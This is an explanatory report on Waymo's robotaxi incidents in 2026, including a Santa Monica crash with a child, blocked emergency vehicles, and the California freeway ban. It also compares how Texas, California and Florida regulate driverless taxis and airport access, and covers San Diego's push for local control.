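On January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl crossing a street near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026) cited Waymo's account that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact.

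Waymo said the child had come out suddenly from behind a double-parked SUV. In the NTSB's slightly different preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were lined up at a stop sign by the school. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the street in front of it, behind a stopped Chevrolet Suburban. The Waymo, coming the other way, had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school.

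A line of cars outside a school at 8:30 a.m. is a warning that children may step into the road, and a car that reacts very quickly to a child may still have been going too fast for the situation. NHTSA therefore opened an investigation on January 28 into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", including whether it kept to the posted speed limits (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026).

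The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone ended about 40 feet before it. Braking distance rises with the square of speed, so slowing from 17 mph to 6 takes about the same distance as stopping from 16 mph. If the Waymo had been going 15 mph and braked just as hard from the same place, it would probably have stopped before reaching the girl.

After the crash, a remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, where it waited for the police. NHTSA is also examining this response. Neither agency seems to have published a final conclusion by early December.

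### Ambulances and fire crews

In April 2026, WIRED's *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse* reported complaints that officials in San Francisco and Austin had made to NHTSA. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, said some problems had returned after improving. The city's fire chief, Patrick Rabbitt, said Waymos were frequently blocking fire stations and that "their default is to freeze."

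A driverless car that stops because it doesn't understand what is happening can block a fire station or an ambulance on a narrow street, although stopping is usually sensible elsewhere. A human driver would normally pull forward, mount a curb or follow a firefighter's hand signals. A Waymo may wait for remote assistance, and even a short wait can matter in an emergency.

Axios (2026) reported that a Waymo picking up a passenger near a mass shooting in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to the scene.

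In a two-page letter dated July 8 to all developers of driverless systems, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that driverless cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones (NHTSA, 2026). News reports that month described the agency as demanding a remedy. Morrison did not name Waymo, but Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) concluded that the company was his target.

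Morrison called the problem a "functional insufficiency", a safety engineering term for a design that doesn't handle a situation well enough, so that the system can be unsafe even when it works as designed. He also rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", and a company that accepts this can't treat each blocked ambulance as a separate accident.

In the letter, Morrison warned developers to focus on the problem immediately and threatened enforcement against those that did not address serious safety concerns. He did not order a recall or set a deadline for a fix. The only deadline was for meetings, which NHTSA planned to schedule by the end of July. NHTSA's accompanying press release, *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, described the letter as a "call to action".

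NHTSA gave no count of the incidents, so it is hard to tell how common they are or whether they have become rarer. Neither the agency nor Waymo seems to have published the outcome of the meetings.

Under California rules announced in the spring, emergency officials can electronically mark an area and require a company to direct its cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A company whose cars don't comply could have its permit restricted or suspended. These orders should help at a large fire in San Diego, though two minutes is a long time for an ambulance stuck behind a stopped car. The rules don't apply in San Antonio or Tampa.

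### Why did California ban Waymo from its freeways?

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. On May 18, 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones on California freeways. The company paused freeway rides that month and filed a recall report in June. The report described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed work zones, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Holt (2026) reported in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that the cars were returning to freeways by July 29.

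Waymo's map shows an open lane in a work zone, as it does in a flood, so the car has to recognize the closure from cones, signs and barriers. At 65 mph, the car travels about 95 feet every second, and people may be working on foot beyond the cones.

The problem returned a little over three months after freeway service resumed. On November 5, three Waymos entered a closed construction area on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

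The next day, a Waymo tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles during a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, officers drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them, often so that crews can clear something from the road ahead. A widely shared video showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

The California DMV, which issues permits for driverless cars, changed Waymo's permit on November 11 to bar driverless freeway operation. The order became public on November 17. DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman told KQED (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*) that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones with workers and equipment present. He said the traffic break had also contributed to the decision.

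KQED reported that the order covered operating and testing on freeways. The order presumably still allows tests with a person at the wheel, because Waymo said it would continue those (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

Waymo pointed out that nobody was hurt on US 101 and that its cars hit nothing, and it described the episodes as "largely isolated incidents". That description is hard to accept because three cars entered the same closure and more than a dozen similar cases had already led to a recall. The lack of injuries is also weak evidence of safety, because a car in a closed lane may miss a crew several times before it hits someone.

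Waymo's claim of 95% fewer serious crashes covers only ordinary streets. The DMV had no comparable evidence that Waymo's cars were safer than human drivers on freeways, but it had evidence that a known fault remained after an attempt to fix it.

### Why did Waymo stop freeway rides in other states?

California's order applies only within the state, but Waymo also suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It told Newsweek that it was temporarily restricting those operations to "evaluate our performance".

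This was voluntary, but carrying on would have been difficult to justify. A car that can't reliably recognize a closed lane in California is unlikely to do much better in Arizona with nearly the same software. A serious crash in another state during the California ban would also have weakened the company's case for restoring its permit.

The California ban has no end date. To resume there, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. The DMV will review the company's corrective measures but has not set a timetable or said publicly what test results it would accept.

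As of early December, Waymo had not announced a return to freeways in any state. It had stopped voluntarily outside California, so it could restart there without the DMV's approval. Rides on ordinary streets continued throughout.

### What did the halt change in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa?

The halt did not change any trips already available in the three cities. Before November, Waymo offered freeway rides only in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

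Regulators' actions made faster trips less likely in the near future. San Diego is the most affected because the state order applies there. Interstate 5 is the obvious fast route from downtown to La Jolla. Waymo can test that route with specialists at the wheel, but it can't start driverless testing there until the DMV lifts the restriction.

When freeway rides begin in San Antonio and Tampa depends mainly on Waymo, since neither Texas nor Florida has imposed a similar ban. The company is unlikely to introduce them in a new city before it is confident in how its cars perform on the freeways where they already drive.

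### The San Diego trolley crossing

On November 17, the day the freeway order became public, a Waymo got stuck on trolley tracks near the County Center/Little Italy station in downtown San Diego. The crossing lights were flashing and the gates had come down. The car damaged one of the gates by reversing through it to get off the tracks, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*. A train was approaching, but there were no reports that it hit the car.

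Backing through the gate was probably the right decision by then, because crossing gates are light enough to break and a damaged gate is much better than a collision with a train. The more serious mistake had been entering the crossing without enough room to clear the tracks on the other side. A driverless car, like a human driver, should wait for that room even when the gates are up.

The available reports don't establish why the car stopped or whether a remote agent was involved. Traffic ahead may have blocked the car, or it may have interpreted the crossing incorrectly and waited in the wrong place. Waiting for remote advice on a street usually only causes a delay, but a car on a railroad track may not have time to wait.

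The San Diego Metropolitan Transit System had already warned state regulators that stopped Waymos could block its tracks. A day after the trolley incident, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reported that local transportation officials were citing it and the freeway ban in asking for more control over driverless cars.

The Machine Record's entry on the trolley incident relies on press reports and doesn't link to any regulator's document about it. One incident can't show how often Waymo's cars make this mistake. But San Diego's trolleys cross streets at many places in the service area, so Waymo needs to find the cause even if no regulator requires it to.

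No comparable incident in San Antonio or Tampa seems to have led a regulator to act in the roughly seven weeks between the October opening and early December. If San Antonio had 40 cars driving Waymo's national average mileage per car, they would have covered roughly 360,000 miles in that time, too few to reveal most rare failures.

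## Who may allow or stop driverless taxis in Texas, California and Florida?

State governments, not cities, decide whether driverless taxis can carry passengers in Texas, California and Florida. California requires permits from two agencies, Texas requires one authorization, and Florida requires no special permit. The federal government regulates the cars themselves and can force a recall. San Diego's city council voted unanimously in September 2026 to ask California for a say over robotaxis, but the resolution does not bind Waymo.

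Waymo apparently needed no new approval to open its service to everyone on October 14. In San Diego, the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) had cleared it on August 14 to charge for driverless rides, effective that day. The approval letter from Huneycutt, a CPUC manager, did not distinguish between invited riders and everyone else, so Waymo could have skipped the waiting list.

### What does the federal government control?

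NHTSA sets safety standards for equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet the standards and don't need NHTSA's approval before selling them. NHTSA can investigate later and order a recall if it finds a defect. States license drivers, write traffic laws and decide who can run a taxi business.

This division is hard to apply when the car drives itself. The software that decides whether to stop for a school bus is part of the vehicle and so a federal matter, but passing the bus breaks a state traffic law. Federal law bars states from setting their own standards for anything a federal vehicle standard already covers. No federal standard yet sets how well an automated system must drive, so states have a lot of room to regulate it.

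Companies that want to remove the steering wheel and pedals still need an exemption from federal standards, which NHTSA can grant for no more than 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer. Waymo's cars have kept the usual controls, so the limit matters more to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, whose vehicle has none.

Congress has been trying to write a broader law since 2017, when the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act. The Senate never passed its own version. A 2026 House proposal with the same name would raise the exemption limit to 90,000 vehicles and restrict states' power to set their own performance rules.

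A narrower bill, Representative Kevin Mullin's AV Emergency Response Coordination Act (H.R. 10033), would require robotaxi companies to communicate better with first responders in emergencies such as power outages, according to The Voice, a San Francisco news outlet. San Francisco's mayor and fire chief support the bill.

Neither bill seems to have become law by early December 2026. Mullin's bill would help cities deal with stopped cars but give them no control over the service. The SELF DRIVE Act could weaken California's regulators without giving San Diego more power.

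### Texas

In 2017, Texas stopped cities from deciding whether driverless taxis may operate. Under Senate Bill 2205, as quoted by the City of Austin, a city or state agency "may not impose a franchise or other regulation" on the operation of a driverless car.

The ban on state agencies mattered as much as the ban on cities, because no agency issued permits that it could later revoke. A company could run driverless taxis if the cars were registered and insured, could obey traffic laws and had a device to record data.

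Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, changed this for the state but not for cities. According to the Texas Legislature's analysis, the bill gives new rulemaking powers to the Public Safety Commission and the board of the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV). Any company that uses automated vehicles commercially to carry goods or passengers now needs TxDMV's authorization, according to the department's *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026).

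TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* explains that the Texas law took effect on September 1, 2025, the last of the rules followed on February 27, 2026, and companies had another 90 days before they needed an authorization. Waymo admitted its first San Antonio riders three days before those last rules took effect. When floodwater carried off one of its cars on April 20, enforcement was more than five weeks away, so Waymo had no authorization that Texas could suspend. Waymo needed an authorization by the time it resumed carrying passengers in San Antonio in September.

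To get an authorization, a company has to state that its cars can obey Texas traffic laws, have a recording device and use a driving system that complies with federal law. The cars must also be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" if the system fails, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026). That usually means pulling over or stopping safely. The company also needs insurance and must give the state police a plan that explains how first responders should handle its cars.

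Texas relies on the company's statements when it authorizes driverless taxis. It does not require a driving test or a minimum test mileage, or compare the company's crash rate with that of human drivers. TxDMV can later restrict, suspend or revoke the authorization if the cars endanger the public.

The Dallas Express reported that the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles will review cars operating in ways that could cause serious bodily injury or death, and that it is unlikely to act on anything less. Driving into deep water should qualify, because a passenger could drown. Blocking a street for half an hour probably would not, though a city is likely to see that problem much more often.

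Anyone in San Antonio can use a public page to check whether a company has an authorization and to file a safety complaint, according to TxDMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements*. The city government can use the same page, but the law gives it no more say than any other complainant.

### California

California splits the decision between two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company's cars can drive on public roads without a human driver, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether the company can carry paying passengers in them. A Los Angeles committee report described this as "dual permitting authority" (Los Angeles City Council, 2025).

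A company applying to the DMV must specify the places and conditions its cars can handle. The DMV issues the permit if satisfied that the cars don't pose an unreasonable risk. The company needs further approval before it expands into a new area, so Waymo needed the DMV's permission for San Diego even though it had been running driverless taxis in San Francisco for years.

California's DMV adopted stricter rules in April 2026. A new applicant must test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. It must then submit a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026).

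A large company can easily meet the mileage requirement. Forty cars, each driving Waymo's national average, would cover 50,000 miles in about a week. Human drivers would be expected to have fewer than 0.2 injury crashes over that distance, so driving it without one is very weak evidence of safety. The safety case matters much more, and its value depends on how hard the DMV's reviewers question it.

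The CPUC oversees the passenger side of the service. Waymo holds a permit as a charter-party carrier, the category that also covers limousines. It must have a DMV deployment permit, insurance and a passenger safety plan, including how riders find the right car and reach a person during the trip, and what happens if someone threatens them. California's cities and counties regulate taxis, and MTS does so for San Diego and nine other cities. A Waymo does much the same job as a taxi, but MTS has no authority over it because it operates under a different kind of permit.

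Since July 1, 2026, police have also been able to send the company a "notice of AV noncompliance" when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. Before then, they couldn't cite anyone because the car had no driver. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the DMV will investigate each notice, decide what the company must fix and, if the company can't fix it, restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

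The notice carries no fine, but it puts Waymo's permit at risk. A fine of a few hundred dollars would hardly affect Waymo, while losing the permit could shut it out of a whole city. The threat works only if the DMV follows up on the notices.

The DMV can also restrict a company without suspending it, by limiting the size of its fleet or the places, speeds and weather in which its cars drive. The freeway ban in November was one such restriction. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023 after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

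### Florida

Florida is the most permissive of the three states. Section 316.85 of the Florida Statutes, as amended in 2019, allows a fully autonomous vehicle to operate with or without a person inside and treats the automated driving system as the operator. A company doesn't have to apply for permission, log test miles or submit a safety case.

The cars must still meet federal vehicle standards, be able to obey traffic laws and be able to stop safely if the driving system fails. When they operate as taxis, section 627.749 requires at least $1 million of liability coverage for death, injury and property damage, plus the state's usual no-fault coverage.

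The insurance rule lets insurers act somewhat like regulators. An insurer that might have to pay $1 million has a reason to ask how safe the cars are, and it can raise its price or refuse to cover them. This puts less pressure on a company as rich as Alphabet, which could afford high premiums. Insurers also care only about harm that leads to claims, and delaying a fire engine may never lead to one.

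Florida bars local governments from imposing taxes, fees, taxi rules or any other requirement on driverless cars, though Tampa's police can still enforce traffic laws. No state agency has issued Waymo a driverless permit, so there is none to withdraw. If a serious fault appeared in Tampa, the quickest remedies would be for Waymo to suspend service voluntarily or for NHTSA to press for a recall.

### How do the three systems compare?

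| | California | Texas | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | DMV for driving, CPUC for paid rides | TxDMV | Nobody, beyond ordinary registration |
| What a company must show | Test miles and a safety case (under the 2026 rules), insurance, passenger safety plan | Statements that the cars can obey traffic laws and stop safely, recording device, insurance, first responder plan | Cars that can obey traffic laws and stop safely, $1 million of insurance |
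| Who can suspend | DMV or CPUC | TxDMV | No agency has a driverless permit to suspend |
| What a city can do | Order cars out of an emergency area, send notices of traffic violations, petition the state | Enforce traffic laws, complain to TxDMV | Enforce traffic laws |

NHTSA's recall power applies in all three states.

### How did San Diego try to get a say?

The dispute began in the MTS Taxicab Advisory Committee, soon after Waymo announced it would bring its service to San Diego. The committee's chair, Sean Elo-Rivera, is also a city councilman and MTS board member. On November 19, 2025, the committee voted 11 to 1 to protest to the DMV and the CPUC and to ask the MTS board to oppose Waymo's deployment.

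The San Diego Metropolitan Transit System's minutes (2025) record the main arguments. Elo-Rivera said Waymo could be an "existential threat" to people who drive for a living. Peter Zschiesche, who represented a taxi workers' group, pointed out that California had let local governments regulate taxis knowing their rules would differ. Alemayehu Tegegne, who runs a cab company, wanted at least a limit on the number of driverless cars. The airport authority's representative cast the only vote against.

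Many of the committee's voting members hold cab permits or drive cabs, so its opposition was unsurprising. It also came only two days before the DMV approved Waymo's expansion into new parts of Southern California, which left little time to influence the decision.

On January 15, 2026, the MTS board voted 12 to 1 to oppose driverless taxi services that operate without meaningful local oversight. It urged the Legislature and Governor Gavin Newsom to let cities decide whether to allow them, according to KPBS's *MTS board opposes expansion of Waymo in San Diego* (2026). The board also authorized staff to take its objections to the state regulators and the airport.

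The board was less divided on local control than its vote suggests. According to its minutes (San Diego Metropolitan Transit System, 2026), the only dissenter, Mark Fleming of Coronado, said he would support an effort that was purely about local control, but he thought this one was meant to hold back the technology. Ronn Hall of Santee voted yes and said that local control was the main purpose.

San Diego's mayor, Todd Gloria, was more supportive, telling KPBS that welcoming services like Waymo's was a way to explore more accessible and sustainable transportation. Gloria has a seat on the MTS board, but his alternate, Henry Foster, attended the January meeting and seconded the motion against Waymo.

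Waymo applied to the CPUC on January 28 and waited 198 days for an answer, compared with 42 and 54 days for its two previous expansions in California. CPUC staff decided the matter on paper, without a public hearing. Elo-Rivera complained that taxi drivers "jump through endless hoops" while companies like Waymo get "a 20-day desk review" (Times of San Diego, 2026). Elo-Rivera was right that it was a desk review, but 20 days is the time the public has to object, not the length of the review.

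MTS and its taxi committee both filed protests. Besides its warning about stopped cars, MTS objected to the harm to the taxi industry and the lack of local authority. Twenty-nine organizations and individuals wrote in support, including the San Diego Regional Chamber of Commerce and Mothers Against Drunk Driving.

CPUC staff did not decide whether MTS was right. Huneycutt wrote that the review covered only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met the commission's existing requirements, that road safety was a matter for the DMV, and that local control belonged in a separate proceeding on driverless taxi policy. This reading of the rules was probably correct, but it left MTS in a poor position because the DMV had approved the expansion before the MTS board voted, and the policy proceeding would not settle Waymo's application.

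The protest may still have had some effect. On May 1, staff sent Waymo questions about major disruptions, a subject close to MTS's concern about stopped cars. Staff also asked how Waymo kept unaccompanied children out of its cars. After Waymo replied, staff opened a second period for objections, but nobody objected.

The CPUC approved the plan on August 14, a week before Aere reported it. An appeal would probably have failed. In 2024, the full commission upheld its staff's approval of Waymo's Los Angeles expansion after opponents asked for a review.

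### What did the city council's resolution change?

On September 14, nearly two weeks after the first invited riders got access, the San Diego City Council unanimously passed a resolution urging state leaders to let cities decide "if and how" driverless cars can operate (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026). The resolution also backed Mullin's emergency bill and protections for workers, according to KOGO News' *SD Rollout Of Autonomous Cars To Slow Down?* (2026).

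The San Diego City Council's resolution on Waymo was a request, so it set no rules for the company and could not delay the October opening. Waymo broke no law by opening to everyone a month after the vote. The headline of Giraudet (2026), *San Diego City Council passes resolution to regulate Waymo and autonomous vehicles*, makes the vote sound stronger than it was.

The council also voted at a bad time, two weeks after the California Legislature had finished passing bills for the year. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new Legislature and a new governor will have to respond to the council.

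In 2024 State Senator Dave Cortese introduced Senate Bill 915, which would have let California's local governments regulate driverless cars. San Francisco passed a resolution supporting it, and the Teamsters (2024) praised the city for doing so, but the bill never became law. In September 2025 Los Angeles's transportation department asked the city council to adopt positions on state and federal legislation about driverless cars (Rubio-Cornejo, *Laws and Regulations Governing the Use of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2025).

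The CPUC could also give cities a formal role without waiting for a new law, through the policy proceeding on driverless taxis that it opened in August 2025. In January 2026, the judge in charge of the proceeding asked companies about San Francisco's December power outage, according to a Waymo filing. But when the commission first allowed paid driverless rides, it refused to let cities veto them because it did not want a patchwork of local rules.

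In November, Murga reported renewed calls for local control. Neither the Legislature nor the CPUC seems to have acted on them by early December.

### Why was there no similar fight in Tampa or San Antonio?

Tampa's mayor, Jane Castor, supported Waymo's arrival, but under Florida law the company could have launched even if she had opposed it. Her support may still help Waymo work with police and firefighters, and it makes a campaign against the service less likely.

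San Antonio's officials seem to have been more practical than enthusiastic. Park police helped Waymo reach the car it lost in Salado Creek, and the city-owned airport provided space for its cars. The city council does not appear to have voted on a resolution like San Diego's, even after the flood and a five-month suspension.

The lack of a dispute in San Antonio and Tampa is weak evidence that people there are happy with the service. California invites objections to each expansion, which gave San Diego's transit agency, MTS, a decision to argue about, a way to protest it and a deadline. Texas and Florida have no comparable process, so an unhappy council member there has little to organize around. San Diego also had an official, Elo-Rivera, who sat on the taxi committee, the transit board and the city council and could raise the issue at all three.

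### Should cities have a say?

The best argument for local control is that cities know their own streets. MTS knows where a stopped car would hold up a trolley, and San Antonio's officials know which creek crossings flood first. MTS's warning about blocked tracks proved justified in November, when a Waymo stopped on trolley tracks. The CPUC had received that warning nine months earlier but had no authority under its own rules to consider it.

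Cities also run most of the services that a stopped car can obstruct. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance, the fire chief has to deal with it right away, while a state agency may hear about it weeks later. Trevellyan (2026) connected the San Diego council's vote to cases in which driverless taxis had impeded first responders (*San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). In March, the San Diego Accessibility Advisory Board had also urged the city, on behalf of disabled and older riders, to take a regulatory role (*Ensuring Equitable and Accessible Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles in San Diego*, 2026).

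Accountability is another reason. San Diegans can vote out a council member who ignores their complaints, but the governor appoints the head of the DMV and the CPUC's commissioners, and few people choose a governor because of robotaxis.

One argument for state control is that a single service area can cover several cities. Waymo's San Antonio area includes several small cities as well as San Antonio. If each could set its own limits on fleet size or hours, a trip of a few miles might fall under several sets of rules, and one small city could block a useful route across the area.

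This is a real problem, but regional rules could solve much of it. MTS already regulates taxis for ten cities, so a cab driver doesn't need a separate permit for each one. It could do the same for driverless cars if the state let it.

Expertise is a stronger reason to keep the main decision with the state. Reviewing a safety case takes engineers who understand sensors, software testing and crash statistics, and having every city hire them would be wasteful. MTS's lawyer told the taxi committee that its staff lacked the expertise even to file a protest with the state agencies and might need outside help.

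A local veto could also protect existing businesses while harming the public. Cab owners have a vote on the MTS committee that advises on taxi policy, but the committee reserves no seat for people who would ride in a Waymo or avoid being hit by a worse driver. If Waymo's cars keep their large safety advantage on ordinary streets, a city that bans them to protect taxi jobs will probably have more injuries as a result.

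State control has worked best when the evidence was dramatic. California's DMV, for example, took Waymo off the freeways within a week of the November incidents. A state agency might not act as quickly on a smaller problem in a single city, such as cars that keep stopping outside the same fire station. In Texas, that complaint might not meet the threshold for action.

Of the two questions in San Diego's resolution, local control therefore makes more sense for how robotaxis operate than for whether they may operate at all. A city could keep them off a particular trolley crossing, close a street to them during a festival or demand data on blocked emergency vehicles, while the state decides whether the cars are safe enough to drive. Companies already have to adapt to local road closures and speed limits, so a short list of restricted places should be manageable.

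California's rules let local emergency officials order driverless cars out of an area. An order lasts only as long as the emergency, so San Diego can't use one to keep cars off a crossing where they might get stuck again. The same rules require companies to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds.

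## How does a driverless taxi service get into an airport?

A driverless taxi company needs permission from the airport as well as the state. The airport's operator controls the terminal roads and curbs, decides which companies can pick up passengers there and charges those companies for it. San Antonio International let Waymo in on March 31, 2026, but the company stopped carrying passengers in the city less than three weeks later. As of early December, Waymo served neither San Diego International nor Tampa International.

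### Why is an airport different from a city street?

Any car that the state allows on the road can use city streets, but terminal roads belong to the airport, which can set conditions for doing business on them. For example, San José Mineta International Airport's *Exhibit A to Ground Transportation Permit for Ground Transportation Providers* (2025) applies to every company that carries passengers to or from the airport, and covers the airport's roadways, parking and terminal buildings. Airports that take federal grants must try to cover their own costs, so they charge most companies that operate there.

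San Antonio mainly restricts airport pickups. The City of San Antonio's *Chapter 33* (2022), the local code on vehicles for hire, allows a taxi with a citywide permit to drop passengers off at the airport. To pick anyone up, the driver needs a separate airport authorization and must pay any fees. Pickups need more control because cars have to wait for people who are still collecting their bags.

The code defines a driver as an individual with a Texas license. It also defines pedicabs, horse-drawn carriages and motorbike sidecars, but not driverless cars.

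Texas also bars cities from regulating how driverless cars operate, and San Antonio owns its airport. The ban probably doesn't stop the city from charging for use of its terminal, since the city would be acting more like a landlord than a regulator. No court seems to have ruled on this, and Waymo has little reason to sue an airport whose cooperation it needs.

Florida's law is clearer. Section 316.85, which stops local governments from regulating driverless cars, still lets airports charge them reasonable fees and choose where they wait and pick up passengers.

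In California, a driverless taxi company needs an airport's permission to carry paying passengers there, in addition to a state permit. Waymo (2025), citing a condition of its state permit, wrote to the CPUC that San José's airport had authorized it to charge for driverless rides there.

As the owner of its airport, San Francisco could demand terms from Waymo that it had no power to demand for its streets. The city can't keep Waymo off those streets, but Waymo spent years negotiating to get into San Francisco International. The first permit, in March 2025, covered only mapping, and the city limited it to 30 days and two cars, with a human driver in each. Waymo also agreed to share some data with the city and not to move "commercial goods" in driverless cars on airport property, Mission Local (2025) reported.

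### How did Waymo start at San Antonio International?

Waymo began serving invited riders in San Antonio on February 24, 2026, and added airport rides five weeks later, on March 31. KSAT (2026) reported that Waymo called itself the first fully autonomous service to offer airport rides in Texas. Arica Gately, who runs Waymo's airport partnerships, said airport trips were among the uses riders requested most.

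The airport service's first run lasted 20 days before the April 20 flood, though CultureMap San Antonio later reported that the flood came "just a few days" after the launch.

Waymo resumed carrying invited passengers in the city on September 17. It is unclear whether airport rides returned the same day. If they did, invited riders had a total of 47 days of airport service before Waymo opened it to everyone on October 14.

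Waymo drops passengers off at the terminal curb and picks them up in the rideshare area. Several similar cars may be waiting there, so a light on the Waymo's roof displays the passenger's initials, according to Axios. With no driver to help with luggage, the passenger uses the app to unlock the hatchback.

San Antonio International Airport was a difficult place to start because curb construction had begun on March 23, eight days before the first rides. The airport expected that phase of the work to last through December and warned of temporary lane changes and reduced curb space. A Waymo has to handle lanes that may not match its map and find a safe gap at a crowded curb, where a human driver might stop briefly in the second lane to let someone out.

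### What does Waymo pay, and what does the airport gain?

Neither Waymo nor the city seems to have published the terms of the company's airport permit. Taxis pay a $1.25 fee for each trip from the airport and must charge at least $20, according to the City of San Antonio's *Ground Transportation Unit* page. Waymo uses the rideshare pickup area, so it may pay the rideshare fee instead.

That fee was due to rise on November 1, 18 days after the opening. The San Antonio Report wrote that the airport had proposed higher charges for rideshares, limousines, shuttles and charters, but not for taxis, which make up less than 2% of its ground transportation business. The newspaper did not report the rideshare amounts. Together with higher parking prices, the changes would raise about $10 million in the 2027 fiscal year.

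Jesus Saenz, the city's director of airports, said in Waymo's October announcement that the airport was "embracing cutting-edge technology and innovation" and that visitors heading downtown and residents catching early flights now had another option. The early flights are the more practical reason for wanting the service, because Waymo runs all night and human drivers may be scarce before dawn. Saenz did not estimate how many travelers would use it.

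The financial benefit is less obvious because parking is one of the airport's largest sources of income outside airline charges. The airport expected $46 million from parking in 2026. If a traveler takes a Waymo instead of parking for four days at the new long-term rate of $20 a day, the airport loses $80 and collects only the trip fees. If the Waymo replaces an Uber, the airport's income probably changes little.

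Most passengers don't park for four days. The airport's net parking revenue averaged $5.75 per departing passenger in 2025, so trip fees of a few dollars could make up for much of the lost parking revenue if Waymo attracts a typical mix of travelers.

The airport has reason to protect this income. Saenz told the council that passenger numbers had fallen 5% from 2025 to 2026, while the airport was paying for $260 million in parking and road projects. One project, a garage and ground transportation center due in 2028, might change where Waymo picks people up.

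### How does San Antonio compare with other airports?

| Airport | First public riders | Where Waymo picks up | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix Sky Harbor | 2023 | Terminals | Long-running service |
| San José | November 12, 2025 | Numbered stops at both terminals | In service |
| San Francisco | January 29, 2026 | Rental Car Center at launch | Selected riders at launch, with plans to admit everyone |
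| San Antonio | March 31, 2026 | Rideshare area | Open to everyone since October 14 |
| Las Vegas | October 2026 | Driverless-car zones at Terminals 1 and 3 | In service, in a city that still had a waiting list |
| Dallas Love Field | None as of August 2026 | Not announced | Driverless testing at the terminals in August |
| Tampa | None | Not announced | Waymo intends to serve it |
| San Diego | None | None | No authorization as of mid-November |

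The Phoenix date comes from *Waymo approved to start testing autonomous vehicles at San Francisco International Airport*, an article from September 2025.

Airports often make Waymo repeat the stages it has already completed in the surrounding city. In September 2025, the City of San Francisco announced a three-phase permit for its airport. Waymo had to test with a specialist at the wheel, then run driverless trips for employees, before it could carry the public. These phases took about 19 weeks. At San José's airport, Waymo went from permit to first public riders in about ten weeks.

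San Francisco also gave Waymo a less convenient pickup point. Waymo had planned to start at a drop-off area a short train ride from the terminals, but when service began, the cars used the Rental Car Center, which also requires a train ride. Waymo (2026) said it hoped to serve the terminals later.

Unlike San Francisco International, San Antonio's airport allowed drop-offs at the terminal from the first day, perhaps partly because it is smaller. San Francisco's airport handles several times as many passengers, so a stopped car there can delay many more people. San Antonio also had only a few dozen Waymos in the whole city, so letting them use the curb was less risky for the airport.

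San José Mineta International Airport gives Waymo its own stop at each terminal, but its guidance on drop-offs is inconsistent. One version of its *App-Based Rideshares* page lets all the services use the departures curb, while another limits Waymo to its designated stops. Riders there are better off following the app.

Las Vegas is the newest of the group. In October, McCarthy reported in *Waymo Expands Driverless Robotaxi Service to Las Vegas Airport* that riders could travel between the airport and anywhere in Waymo's 24-square-mile service area. The area is less than half the size of San Antonio's but includes the main resort districts, where many of the airport's passengers are going.

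### Will San Diego and Tampa get airport service?

Before Waymo had carried any passengers in San Diego, the city's taxi committee asked the full Metropolitan Transit System board to support a ban on driverless vehicles at the airport "to protect airport ground transportation workers and ensure public safety," according to the Times of San Diego.

The concern about workers is understandable, because airport trips are valuable to drivers. The safety argument is weaker for serious crashes, since cars move slowly at a terminal. But a Waymo that stops and waits for help could block a busy approach road and cause passengers stuck behind it to miss their flights.

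The San Diego County Regional Airport Authority, a public agency separate from MTS, decides whether to impose the ban. The authority's representative cast the taxi committee's only vote against protesting Waymo's expansion. This suggests the authority may be more open to the service, though the vote doesn't commit it to anything.

The authority can also keep Waymo out without a formal ban by not authorizing it. In mid-November, San Diego International Airport's *Ride Services* page listed Uber, Lyft, Wingz and PrimeTime as the authorized rideshare companies, but not Waymo.

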